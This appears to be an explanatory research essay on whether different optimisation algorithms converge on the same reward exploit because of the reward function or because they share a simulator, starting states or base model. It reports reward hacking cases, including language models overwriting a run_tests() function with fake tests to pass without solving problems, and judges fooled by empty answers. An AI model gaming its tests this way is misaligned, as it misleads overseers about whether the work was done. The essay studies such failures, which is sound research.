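# Do different optimisation algorithms find the same reward exploit because of the reward, or because of what they share?

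## What is the claim that different algorithms find the same exploit?

Reward hacking is a common failure in machine learning in which a system earns a high score without doing the task its designers intended. Researchers have reported it in simulated robots, video-game players and language models, and under search procedures that work in quite different ways. Sometimes two of these procedures find what looks like the same exploit. One possible explanation is that the exploit comes from the scoring rule itself. But the procedures usually have other things in common, which may include the simulator, the available commands, the starting positions or a pretrained network, and any of these could also produce the agreement.

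A policy is a rule that uses what the system currently observes to pick the next action, or to assign a probability to each possible action. In modern systems the rule is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. An episode is one attempt at the task from start to end, such as one boat race or one answer to one question. Designers often care about an outcome that is hard to write down, so they score something measurable instead, and that score is called the proxy reward. An optimiser is any procedure that searches for a policy, or for a single output, with a high proxy reward.

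An exploit is behaviour that scores highly on the proxy reward without doing the intended task. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm learned to turn the red block upside down, which also raises that face and is much easier than stacking. If an unrelated optimiser also ended up flipping the block, that would be exploit convergence, in which different optimisers reach the same exploit.

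### Four kinds of optimiser

No optimiser can try everything, so each relies on random variation to generate candidates. Where the randomness enters affects which behaviours the optimiser ever gets to score. (A single number, the seed, fixes all of a run's random choices, and runs that differ only in seed are repetitions of one experiment.)

In policy-gradient reinforcement learning, the randomness is in the actions. The policy assigns probabilities to actions, the optimiser samples from them, and the episode produces a total reward. For each action taken, the optimiser computes the change in parameters that would make that action more probable, and scales the change by the reward that followed. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that in the simplest version, REINFORCE, a sequence of actions becomes more likely if its discounted reward is positive and less likely otherwise.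 GRPO, a common variant for language models, samples a group of answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. These methods can only reinforce behaviour that the policy samples.

An evolution strategy perturbs the parameters instead. It makes a population of copies of the policy, adds random noise to the parameters of each, runs every copy and records its score. It then moves the original parameters towards the noise that scored well:

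θ ← θ + (α / nσ) · Σ Fᵢ εᵢ

Here θ is the parameters, εᵢ the noise added to copy i, Fᵢ that copy's score, n the number of copies, σ the size of the noise and α the step size. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, note that this method climbs a blurred version of the original objective, in which each point's value is an average over its neighbourhood. A trick that works only at one exact setting of the parameters therefore scores much lower on the blurred version. They also saw a simulated humanoid learn to walk sideways and backwards, gaits they never observed with the policy-gradient method TRPO. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used the method to tune large language models with billions of parameters, using only 30 perturbed copies at a time. Each copy answered deterministically,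 so every difference in score came from the parameter noise.

Quality-diversity search keeps the best solution of each behavioural type. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) sets out the standard algorithm, MAP-Elites. The user chooses a few features, such as a robot's height and weight, and divides their ranges into a grid of cells. The algorithm generates some random solutions, tests them and files each in the cell that matches its features. It then repeatedly picks an occupied cell at random, makes a randomly altered copy of the occupant, tests the copy, and keeps it if its cell is empty or if it outscores the current occupant. This complicates claims that different algorithms converge on the same exploit, because a solution only has to beat others of its own type, so an exploit can hold a cell with a mediocre score. Finding it there shows that the behaviour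 is possible in the simulator, but not that the reward ranks it above the alternatives.

Best-of-n sampling changes no parameters. It draws n independent outputs from a base model (a pretrained network), scores each with the proxy reward and returns the highest scorer. Only the draws are random. If the base model produces an exploit with probability p, the chance that at least one of the n draws contains it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For an exploit that appears once in a thousand outputs, that is about 10% with 100 draws and 63% with 1,000. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare the risk to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be whoever most overestimated the item's value. The top-scoring output also tends to be one that the proxy reward overrates, and a larger n makes this worse.

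### The reward function and the effective objective

Researchers usually formalise such tasks as a Markov decision process. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) sets out its parts. The process has a set of states s, which are the situations that can arise, and a set of actions a. A transition model T gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action; in a simulated task, T is the simulator. A starting distribution d₀ gives the probability of each opening state. The reward function R(s, a) assigns a number to each action in each state. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count by multiplying a reward at step t by γᵗ.

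The worth of a policy π is its expected return, the discounted reward it collects on average over all the ways an episode could go. Skalse and colleagues write this as a sum over every pairing of state and action:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a; π)

F is the discounted visit count. It measures how often the policy takes action a in state s, with a visit at step t counting as γᵗ:

F(s, a; π) = Σ γᵗ · Pr(sₜ = s and aₜ = a)

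R works like a price list here and F like the quantities bought. For a given policy, R has no influence on the quantities. The probability of being in state s at the outset is d₀(s), and each later step follows from the one before it through T:

Pr(sₜ₊₁ = s′) = Σ Pr(sₜ = s) · π(a | s) · T(s′ | s, a)

Changing T or d₀ can change a fixed policy's visit counts and return, even when R stays the same.

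The best policy can also change while R stays the same. Suppose that in a boat game, hitting a target earns 1 point, crossing the finish line earns 5 and ends the episode, the targets are ten moves from the line, and γ is 0.9. If targets reappear as soon as the boat hits them, a boat that starts beside them can circle forever and collect 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which is 10. Heading straight for the line is worth only 5 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 1.7, so circling is better. If T changes so that targets stay down once hit, circling earns only 1 point and heading for the line is better. Finishing is also better if the targets reappear but d₀ changes so that the boat starts at the finish line, because finishing earns 5 at once and the ten-move trip to the targets reduces the value of circling to about 3.5.

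Something close to the first game happened in CoastRunners, a real racing game. An agent trained by reinforcement learning circled in a lagoon, knocked over three targets each time they reappeared, and scored on average 20% more than human players. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 accounts of surprising AI behaviour, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) suggest that the agent would probably not have learned to do this on a track with no lagoon or with slightly different target positions. They conclude that one has to analyse the whole environment along with the reward function.

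The effective objective is J, the expected total reward in the environment where the optimiser runs. People use "the reward" to mean either R or J, which makes shared exploits easy to misread. Krakovna and colleagues, for example, attribute such behaviour to a misspecified task and not to a flaw in the learning algorithm. They count the choice of training environment as part of the task specification, so their claim is closer to one about J, although it can sound like one about R.

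The same scheme covers language models. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, an action is the next word or piece of a word, and T appends it to the text. The starting distribution is the distribution of prompts.

### A modest claim and a strong one

Dharna and colleagues compare exploits found by evolutionary search with similar ones found by reinforcement learning, including paired cases in simulated locomotion. They conclude that "reward hacking is not specific to a particular optimization algorithm".

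Taken literally, this claim is modest. It concerns reward hacking as a type of failure, so finding some exploit under each of several optimisers is enough to support it, even if the exploits differ. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, also makes a simple argument for it, using the example of a scorer that rewards length without properly checking correctness. Training can make a model wordier, best-of-n selection can favour the wordier candidates, and a search over prompts can add an instruction to elaborate. Wahi ran no new language-model experiments, but the argument hardly needs one, because the scorer gives long answers too much credit however they are produced.

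The strong claim is that the reward determines the particular exploit, so optimisers of any kind, given this R, will tend to find the same one. The two claims have different practical consequences. Dharna and colleagues note that designers generally need to change what they reward when the reward is flawed, but usually need to repair the environment when the loophole is there. An engineer who accepts the strong claim will rewrite the reward when two algorithms find the same exploit, even though the fault may be in the simulator.

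A recent experiment shows why evidence for the modest claim doesn't carry over to the strong one. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) used GRPO to train a small language model on mathematics problems, with other language models judging its answers. Some of these judges accept a lone opening brace, or the words "Thought process:", as a correct answer. Before training, the researchers measured how often the starting model produced each degenerate answer and how often the judge accepted it. An exploit took hold in 12 of the main runs, and in all 12 the first to do so was the answer with the highest product of these two rates. The answer that the judge accepted most often came first in only 6.

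In one set of three runs, the judge, and so the proxy reward, stayed the same while the starting model's habits varied. The first exploit still changed, and it was the degenerate answer the judge favoured most in only one run. The researchers had to plant the degenerate answers in the starting model by fine-tuning, because at this scale it almost never produced them unprompted. The result therefore shows that the starting model can determine which exploit comes first, but not how often it does so in ordinary training. The reward also mattered, since no exploit took hold in any run against a judge that accepted almost none of these answers.

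### What the optimisers may share

That leaves two hypotheses about any observed case of exploit convergence. The reward explanation is that the optimisers find the same exploit because the reward function itself favours it. The shared-setup explanation is that they find it because of something else they have in common. Both can be partly true of the same case. The match rate is the probability that two independent runs end in the same exploit. Once the runs share only R, the match rate should stay high if the reward explanation is right and fall if the shared-setup explanation is right.

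Several of the candidate components help determine the effective objective or the policies available for maximising it. The most obvious is the simulator. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was supposed to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Any optimiser that runs in the same simulator can exploit a bug of that kind. When the simulator is itself a learned model, researchers call this model exploitation. Another candidate is the action space, the set of commands a policy can issue, including their units, limits, resolution and timing. In a hide-and-seek game that Dharna and colleagues recount, the seekers learned to "surf" on top of boxes to reach the hiders. This was possible only because their controls let them push themselves along without touching the ground.

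Different optimisers can also share starting states. If every episode starts a few steps from an exploit, any optimiser is likely to find it early. For language models, the equivalent is a shared set of prompts, which can have a large effect. In the runs that Lyu and colleagues started from models with planted answers, exploits took hold in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems and in none of 12 on easy ones. On a hard problem, an accepted exploit is often the only rewarded answer in its group, so GRPO reinforces it strongly.

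Other shared components affect what a policy can respond to, or which policies the search reaches, even if T, d₀ and R stay the same. One is the encoding of observations. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent playing Pokémon Red that earned reward for seeing new screens and stayed in front of animated water and flowers. They attribute this to the combination of the novelty reward, the random animations and the agent's direct view of raw pixels. Another is the network architecture. When Salimans and colleagues added noise to a standard network for Atari games, the perturbed copies in some games tended to repeat one action whatever was on the screen. Changing the network's normalisation largely fixed this. Two optimisers that use the same network may therefore easily reach the same behaviours. For language models, the base model may be the most important shared component. Policy gradients,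 evolution strategies and best-of-n sampling all start from its existing behaviour, so all three can easily find an exploit that it already produces once in a hundred answers.

Wahi advises researchers who compare optimisation methods to hold the environment and the available actions fixed. This is sound advice for testing whether the methods differ, since it prevents a difference in the environment from being mistaken for a difference between methods. But if the methods agree, holding these conditions fixed leaves everything the methods share as a possible cause of the agreement.

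## When does agreement between algorithms tell us about the reward?

Suppose a policy-gradient run and an evolution strategy end in the same exploit, and a researcher concludes that the reward is at fault. The full argument is:

1. The optimisers work differently.
2. They reached the same exploit.
3. Optimisers that work differently would be unlikely to reach the same exploit unless the reward favoured it.
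4. So the reward probably favours it.

Two optimisers can use different algorithms and still run in the same simulator with the same network. Stegenga and Menon, in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, distinguish two kinds of independence. Lines of evidence may depend on different materials, assumptions or theories, or they may be probabilistically independent (roughly, learning one result doesn't change the probability of the other). They argue that the first kind, as people usually understand it, is not enough to justify an argument from agreement.

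Whether two exploits count as the same depends on how specifically they are described. In the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, a lone opening brace and the words "Thought process:" both fooled judges. They are one exploit if described as "an empty answer that fools the judge", but two if described by their exact text. A loose description makes a match likely whichever explanation is right, so the match is weaker evidence. The match rate between repeated runs of one algorithm gives a baseline for comparison.

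Inferring from agreement that the reward is responsible depends mostly on the claim that agreement would otherwise be unlikely. *Seeing Things*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a book by Hudson on scientific observation, gives a general version of this claim. If two distinct processes produce the same report, the report is less likely to be an artefact of either, because independent processes would rarely produce the same artefact. The philosopher William Wimsatt does the arithmetic in a 1981 essay, reprinted in *Characterizing the Robustness of Science* (Soler, Trizio and colleagues, 2012). If each of n methods has probability p of giving a misleading result, and their failures are independent, the probability that they all mislead is pⁿ. With three methods and p = 0.1, that is one in a thousand.

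The arithmetic changes if the methods share a weak point. If all three use the same instrument, and it is faulty one time in ten, then all three will be wrong together one time in ten. A bug in a shared simulator can have the same effect. If the bug is easy to find and exploiting it earns more reward than the intended behaviour, it is not surprising that different optimisers agree.

### The odds calculation

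Bayes' rule shows how much an observation should change the odds between two hypotheses. One multiplies the earlier odds by the ratio of the probabilities that the hypotheses gave to the observation:

new odds = old odds × Pr(agreement | reward explanation) / Pr(agreement | shared-setup explanation)

Suppose agreement has probability 0.9 under both the reward explanation and its rival. The ratio is 0.9/0.9 = 1, so agreement doesn't change the odds. Adding a third optimiser to the same setup helps little, because it is also likely to agree under both explanations.

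Now suppose the researcher replaces the simulator, the suspected cause of the agreement, and keeps the reward function. If the reward explanation is right, the optimisers should still usually agree on the old exploit, say with probability 0.8, which is a little lower than before because the exploit may be harder to find in the new simulator. If the shared-setup explanation is right, the cause of the agreement is gone, so the old exploit should reappear in all the runs only by coincidence, say with probability 0.1. If it does reappear in all of them, the odds in favour of the reward explanation rise by a factor of 0.8/0.1 = 8. Someone who started at even odds should now be about 89% confident in it, and someone who started at four to one against it should be about 67% confident.

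If the optimisers no longer agree on the old exploit, the factor is instead 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, which lowers a probability of 50% to about 18%.

The factor of 8 holds only if the replacement removes the suspected cause. If the new simulator is built on the old one's physics code and has the same bug, agreement still has probability 0.9 under the shared-setup explanation. The factor is then 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89, so continued agreement is very slight evidence against the reward explanation.

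### Levins, his critics and Schupbach

Philosophers of science call this kind of inference robustness analysis, and have debated it since *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (Levins, 1966). A result is robust if several different methods produce it. Every mathematical model of a population simplifies, so a biologist can't easily tell whether a result depends on the biology or on the simplifications. Levins proposed treating the same problem with several models that make different simplifications but share a biological assumption. If the models give similar results, those results depend relatively little on the details of any one model.

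One of Levins's examples is the proposition that species in an uncertain environment evolve to use a broad range of conditions. He derived it from three models, one with two distinct habitats, one with a continuous range of environments, and one with a simple genetic system.

A less famous example in the same paper is closer to the problem of shared exploits. The standard equation for population growth and a quite different model with many species of predator and prey both imply that a high rate of increase leads to a smaller average population. Levins nevertheless rejected this result as fragile. In these models, a high rate of increase speeds up growth when the population is small, but it also has the unintended effect of speeding up the crash when the population is too large. Adding a term for outside predation to the growth equation can reverse the result. So the two models agreed because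 they shared an accidental feature.

Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected that Levins's procedure requires the models to share an assumption, so they cannot be independent. If that assumption is false, all the models may agree on a false result. Bycroft (2010), in *Going Outside the Model*, quotes their verdict that the idea of robustness "lacks proper definition".

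Wimsatt defended robustness analysis but described a case where it had misled a field. Most leading evolutionary theorists had come to doubt that group selection, in which some groups of organisms outcompete others, was an important force in evolution. Twelve mathematical models seemed to support them, since almost all predicted that group selection would matter only in very special circumstances. Then the biologist Wade tested group selection on laboratory populations of flour beetles and found that it could overpower individual selection acting in the opposite direction. Wade went back to the models and identified five biologically unrealistic assumptions that many of them shared, each of which by itself made group selection look weaker. Every model made at least three of these assumptions, and five models made all of them. Some of the modellers had been sympathetic to group selection,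 so a shared prejudice against it doesn't explain the pattern. Wimsatt attributed it to their shared habits of simplification and called the agreement an illusion of robustness.

*Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (Schupbach, 2018) argues that robustness does not require full independence. Hardly any real case would meet that requirement. The paper's main example is Brownian motion. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw particles from pollen grains jiggling in water, and at first suspected that the motion was peculiar to that plant's pollen. But particles from other plants moved too. To test whether the cause was some vital force in organic matter, Brown tried powdered minerals, which also moved. These experiments had nearly everything in common, and success in one was a good reason to expect success in the next. They were still good evidence, because each one eliminated a particular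 rival explanation. The physicist Jean Perrin later drew on them to argue that the motion came from within the fluid.

On Schupbach's account, a new result supports a hypothesis H over a rival H′ when H makes the result nearly certain and H′ makes it nearly impossible. The figures of 0.8 and 0.1 above meet a weaker version of this condition. H gains more support if H′ was plausible beforehand and fitted the earlier evidence well, so eliminating a far-fetched rival adds little. Schupbach also counts two hypotheses as competitors if both can be true but accepting one removes the evidence's support for the other. This applies here because a reward function and a simulator can both be flawed, but if a simulator bug fully explains the agreement, the agreement is no longer evidence about the reward.

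Running a second optimiser in the same setup tests whether the exploit is specific to the first algorithm. If policy gradients had found the exploit only because of how they sample actions, an evolution strategy would probably have missed it, so that explanation becomes much less likely when both find it. The test can't rule out the simulator, the starting states or the base model as the cause, because both optimisers used them.

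Eliminating one rival explanation also makes any remaining rivals more probable. Suppose a researcher gives the reward explanation a probability of 40%, a shared simulator 40%, and a shared base model 20%. The researcher replaces the simulator, and the optimisers still agree. If continued agreement had probability 0.8 under the reward and base-model explanations but 0.1 under the simulator explanation, the new probabilities are about 62% for the reward, 8% for the simulator and 31% for the base model. The reward explanation is still only twice as probable as the base-model explanation. A researcher who considered only the reward and the simulator would have given the reward explanation 89%.

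Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023), in *Robustness analysis*, describe the evidential value of the practice as contested, and Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, examines the limits of Schupbach's account when the different methods are all models. Optimisation runs have one advantage over Levins's models. The question is what caused a result inside a system the researcher built, so the researcher can often change one part of the system and run it again, as Brown did with the particles.

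### How many independent witnesses?

A researcher who can't replace the shared components might hope to make up for it with more optimisers. A standard formula from statistics shows why this works badly. Record a 1 for each optimiser that ends in the exploit and a 0 for each that doesn't, and take the average over n optimisers. If the results are independent and each has variance σ², the variance of the average is σ²/n. If every pair of results has correlation r, it is larger:

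variance of the average = (σ²/n) · (1 + (n − 1)r)

The effective number of witnesses is the number of independent optimisers that would give an equally precise average:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With five optimisers and r = 0.8, the effective number is 5/4.2, or about 1.2, so agreement among all five is little more evidence than the result from one. Adding more optimisers barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, or 1.25 here. Reducing the correlation helps far more. At r = 0.2, the same five optimisers count as about 2.8.

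Annan and Hargreaves (2017) complain that climate researchers often mention independence but rarely define it, and the same could easily happen here with r. Suppose we run all the optimisers in many setups, each with the same reward function but its own simulator, starting states and network. If the optimisers tend to find the exploit together in some setups and miss it together in others, r is high. The reward function can't cause this shared variation, because it is the same in every setup. Nobody can estimate r from runs in a single setup, however many there are, because everything the optimisers share stays fixed throughout.

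Climate science has a well-documented version of this problem. Dozens of research groups simulate the atmosphere and oceans, and agreement between their models can look like independent confirmation. Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, note that researchers typically treat the average over all models as the best prediction, assuming that the models provide statistically independent information. But the groups share a great deal of code. Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2022), in *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity*, describe how one group may copy another's model and develop it under a new name, which outsiders can easily mistake for an independent model. They traced the ancestry of 167 models. In a later version of the work, Kuma et al. (2023) sorted these into 12 main families and found that models in the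 same family often have similar climate properties.

The loss of independent information can be large. As Kuma and colleagues report, Pennell and Reichler compared the errors of 24 models and estimated that they were equivalent to only about 8 independent models. In the formula above, an average correlation of 0.09 would produce the same reduction.

Kuma and colleagues also point out that similar output can't settle whether two models are independent, because the models may share code or may both be approaching the truth. They cite an experiment in which researchers assembled water-cycle models from known modules, but could not fully reconstruct how the models were related from their output alone. Kuma and colleagues therefore used the development history of climate models to identify related ones, and gave those less weight in the average. This partly reconciled the differences between two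 generations of climate models.

Two optimisation runs may end in the same exploit because of the reward or because they share a simulator. Studying the exploit more closely may not reveal which, so a list of what the runs share is more informative. The list also shows when a supposedly independent replication isn't independent, as when two research teams use different algorithms but download the same simulator.

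However, algorithms that share a component may agree for some other reason. Kuma and colleagues note that a group may build on an existing model because it is good, and the related models may then agree because they are all roughly right. Similarly, two optimisers may share a perfectly accurate simulator and reach the same exploit because the reward favours it.

### Is a simulator flaw part of the objective?

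An optimiser maximises whatever score it gets, so a bug that raises the score is part of the effective objective J, but not of the reward function R. J can therefore favour an exploit even when there is nothing wrong with R, and anyone who makes a claim about convergence has to say whether they mean J or R.

To test whether J favours the exploit, a researcher can run the exploit and the intended behaviour in the same environment and compare their scores, which is more direct than comparing algorithms. In CoastRunners, one optimiser was enough to show that circling outscored the human players. A higher score alone doesn't explain why several optimisers converge, because they also have to reach the behaviour. In the runs by Lyu and colleagues, that depended on the starting model as well as the judge.

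A claim about the reward R has to hold across environments. The exploit should remain attractive when the simulator or the starting states change, at least as long as the behaviour is still possible.

Some exploits depend on both R and the simulator, and for these it is more useful to ask which changes the exploit would survive than to ask which of the two caused it. In the boat game of the previous section, a designer could stop the circling by changing the simulator so that targets stay down once hit, or by changing the reward so that it rewards each target only once (which requires the state to record earlier hits). Either repair would work, so the success of one doesn't show that the part it changed was the cause.

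The answer matters when choosing a repair. Imagine a simulated robot that earns a point for every metre it moves forward. Walking takes it 10 metres, but a bug in how the simulator handles contact with the ground can fling it 50. Fixing the bug makes walking the better choice again, with no change to the reward. If the designer instead adds a penalty for being flung, the bug remains, and the next optimiser may find another way to use it. Better physics would not help with the arm that flipped its Lego block, because turning a block over is also possible in an accurate simulator, so the designer has to change what the reward measures.

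Whether the flaw is in the reward or the simulator also matters for predicting whether an exploit will work elsewhere. On real ground, the robot that learned to fling itself will probably fall over, because its exploit depended on a bug that the real world doesn't have. A real arm, however, can still flip the block and collect the reward. A flaw in R can be exploited wherever R is used and the behaviour is possible, although an optimiser may not always settle on it, as Lyu and colleagues found with easy problems.

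## How much do repeated runs of one algorithm agree?

Two runs of the same algorithm that differ only in seed can end in different exploits. Depending on the setup, the seed determines the network's initial parameters, the order of the training problems and the actions the policy samples. Small early differences can then grow, because training reinforces whatever the run found first. If runs of algorithm A often disagree with each other, a disagreement between A and algorithm B may be due to the seeds alone. Any comparison between algorithms therefore needs a baseline of how often runs of each algorithm agree with one another.

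### Match rates within and between algorithms

Let p_A(e) be the probability that a run of algorithm A ends in exploit e. Two independent runs of A both end in e with probability p_A(e)². Adding this up over all the exploits gives the probability that the two runs match:

match rate within A = Σ p_A(e)²

For one run of A and one run of B, the corresponding sum is:

match rate between A and B = Σ p_A(e) · p_B(e)

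A run can also end without finding an exploit. Two such runs don't count as a match here, because they don't show which exploit the optimisers tend to find.

Suppose a task offers two exploits. Algorithm A ends in the first with probability 0.9, in the second with probability 0.05, and in neither with probability 0.05. For B the probabilities are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Two runs of A end in the same exploit with probability 0.9² + 0.05², or about 0.81, and two runs of B do so with probability 0.1² + 0.8² = 0.65. For one run of A and one of B, the probability is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.13. Runs of the same algorithm match much more often than runs of different ones, so A and B favour different exploits.

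Now suppose the task offers ten exploits, and each algorithm ends in each of them with probability 0.1. The algorithms have identical distributions, but the match rate between them is 10 × 0.1², or 0.1, which is even lower than before. A researcher who ran each algorithm once would see two different exploits nine times out of ten, and might wrongly conclude that the algorithms have different tendencies. They rarely match because each varies so much from run to run, and two runs of the same algorithm also match with probability 0.1.

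A fair test compares the match rate between the algorithms with the average of the two rates within them. Expanding the squared differences shows why:

Σ (p_A(e) − p_B(e))² = within A + within B − 2 × between

The left side can't be negative, so the rate between the algorithms can't exceed the average of the rates within them. The two are equal only if A and B have the same probability of ending in each exploit. The difference is about 0.60 in the first example and zero in the second.

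One can estimate the match rate within an algorithm by counting the pairs of runs that end in the same exploit. If seven of ten runs end in one exploit and three in another, 21 + 3 = 24 of the 45 possible pairs match, or 53%. Squaring the observed shares and adding them gives 58%, which is too high on average because it counts each run as matching itself. The 45 pairs reuse the same ten runs, so they provide much less information than 45 independent pairs would.

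A high match rate between runs of one algorithm doesn't by itself support the reward explanation, because the runs also share the rest of the setup, including any pretrained checkpoint.

### The Q*bert bug

An early study of Atari games shows that a claim about what an algorithm finds can be based on only a few runs. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) compared two evolution strategies on eight games. One was their own version of the method of Salimans and colleagues. The other was a simpler "canonical" method from the 1970s, which moves the parameters towards a weighted average of only the best perturbed copies (50 of 798 in the main comparison).

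The researchers trained each method three times on each game and tested each final policy in 30 episodes with slightly different openings. In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms while avoiding enemies. The mean scores were:

| Method and training time | Best run | Middle run | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salimans method, 1 hour | 8,275 | 1,400 | 1,250 |
| Canonical method, 1 hour | 8,000 | 6,625 | 5,850 |
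| Salimans method, 5 hours | 12,775 | 5,075 | 4,300 |
| Canonical method, 5 hours | 263,242 | 16,673 | 5,137 |

The canonical method had found a bug. The policy completed the first level and then jumped from platform to platform, seemingly at random. For reasons the researchers could not identify, the game did not advance to the second level, the platforms started to blink, and the score climbed to nearly a million before the episode's time limit. The policy didn't always manage this and scored low in 22 of the 30 evaluations. Eight scores of nearly a million would account for the mean of 263,242.

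The canonical method also found a quite different way to score. The agent collected some points, then stopped trying to finish the level and began baiting an enemy. When the enemy was right beside it, the agent jumped off the platform and the enemy followed. The agent lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for an extra one, so the agent could repeat the cycle. The paper does not say which run produced this loop. The run may not be in the table, because the researchers also trained the canonical method with five other values for the number of copies it uses.

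One algorithm thus reached at least two exploits in the same game, though possibly with different settings. Training time also mattered. After the shorter training, no run had a mean score above 8,275, so a study that stopped there would have shown no sign of the bug.

Researchers often clip rewards when training reinforcement learning agents on Atari, so that a large payoff counts no more than a small one. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not. They think this made their agents concentrate on high-value behaviour, such as hitting the mother ship in Space Invaders every time it appeared. A policy-gradient run with clipped rewards would maximise a different reward function, so if it missed the Q*bert bug, the clipping could be the reason.

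In two other games, most of the runs agreed on poor behaviour. In Seaquest, the agent dived to the bottom of the sea and shot left and right until it ran out of oxygen. The researchers describe this as a local optimum that is easy to reach, and believe evolution strategies have trouble leaving it because it scores far more than random play. After the longer training, one canonical run averaged about 2,850 points, while the other five runs averaged between 947 and 1,424. Runs can therefore agree on a behaviour because it is easy to find, even when another behaviour scores higher.

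### What three runs can establish

None of the three longer runs of the Salimans method scored high enough to suggest the Q*bert bug. If each run finds the bug with probability p, the chance that all three miss it is (1 − p)³. This chance stays above 5% until p reaches about 63%, so by the usual 95% standard, three misses are compatible with any true rate up to that level.

The canonical method found the bug in one of three runs, which is compatible with any true rate from about 1% to 91%. Even if the two methods were equally likely to find the bug, a single find in six runs would have to come from one of them. The table is therefore almost no evidence that the methods differ in how often they find it.

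Unanimous agreement is just as weak as evidence. If all three runs of an algorithm end in the same exploit, the true rate could be as low as 37%, in which case two new runs would both end in that exploit only 14% of the time. Larger samples narrow the range considerably. If none of ten runs finds an exploit, the upper limit on its true rate is 26%, and if none of 30 does, the limit is about 10%.

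More test episodes can't replace more seeds, because they only give information about one trained policy. *Let's Play Again* (2019) separates the randomness of training Atari agents from the variability of a single trained agent. Either can hide an exploit. Someone who watched one episode of the Q*bert policy would have had a 73% chance of missing the bug, or about 39% after watching three.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah ten times with TRPO, changing only the random seed. They divided the runs into two groups of five and compared the average learning curves. The groups differed so much that a standard test gave p = 0.0016, which would normally suggest two different algorithms. There are 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, and some are bound to produce large differences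 by chance. But a researcher with only five runs can't tell whether they are unrepresentative. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep reinforcement learning paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed had used five seeds or fewer.

Henderson and colleagues measured scores, not exploits, but two of their other findings apply here. They found that researchers often reported only the best of several runs. This selection is probably worse for exploits, because a run that breaks the game is more interesting to report than one that fails to learn. They also found that three implementations of TRPO with the same default network averaged 1,939, 834 and 205 points on HalfCheetah. A researcher who takes the baseline runs from one codebase and the comparison runs from another may therefore mistake a difference in code for a difference between algorithms.

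### How often do repeated runs hack?

In *Steering RL Training*, every run without a countermeasure learned the same reward hack within about 80 to 100 training steps. Each run used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to solve programming problems. The prompt mentions that a function called run_tests() will check the answer. If the model writes its own function with that name, the new function replaces the real one, so the model can pass without solving the problem. Before training, Qwen3-4B did this or tried to in 0.09% of its answers.

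That experiment used three seeds per setup. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) used ten seeds in a later version of the environment. Without monitoring, every run on hard problems ended in reward hacking, but only 60% of runs on easier problems did. If difficulty had no effect, there would be only about a 4% chance that all four runs that avoided hacking were in the easier group. Training the easier runs for twice as long changed little, so those four probably weren't just slower to start hacking.

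If test overwriting is counted as a single exploit, the estimated match rate between GRPO runs is 100% on the hard problems and 33% (15 of 45 pairs) on the easier ones. If another algorithm matched GRPO in a third of pairs, that would be far below GRPO's agreement with itself on the hard problems, but equal to it on the easier ones.

Even when every run of an algorithm eventually hacks, some start much sooner than others. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, recorded 325 training runs on programming problems. They defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers were hacks. For each of eight training recipes, they had ten runs with different seeds, which they repeatedly split into two groups of five. The median onsets of the two groups differed by 24% on average, and by 45% for the worst recipe. If a researcher stops training at a fixed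 step, some of this variation in timing will look like variation in outcome, because one run will already have an exploit that another would have found later.

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, found that seeds can matter more than a change of reward. They trained a language model to decide when to speak up in a group conversation, using one reward for correct decisions and another that added a bonus if the decision depended on the model's own written reasoning. Results varied more across three seeds with the first reward than between the two rewards. Mendi and Bent conclude that researchers should count training runs, not individual test examples, as their observations. The same applies to exploits, because a thousand hacked answers from one run are very reliable evidence of what that run learned but only one observation of what the algorithm tends to find.

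### When do two exploits count as the same?

All of these figures depend on how the researcher labels the outcomes. If the two exploits in the first example share the label "an exploit", A ends in that outcome with probability 0.95 and B with probability 0.9. The match rate between A and B then rises from 0.13 to about 0.86, almost exactly the average of the match rates within each algorithm, so the figures no longer show the real difference between the algorithms.

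Finer labels lower the match rate. The models in *Steering RL Training* wrote six kinds of fake test function. Some returned at once without checking anything, some checked only a few hard-coded cases, and some used wrong test cases that fitted the model's own solution. Others printed results without checking them, suppressed the errors that a failed test should raise, or ran only the simple examples from the problem statement. These count as one exploit if the label is "overwrites the tests" and six if the label is the method. If runs settled on the six methods with equal probability, the match rate would fall from 1 to 0.17.

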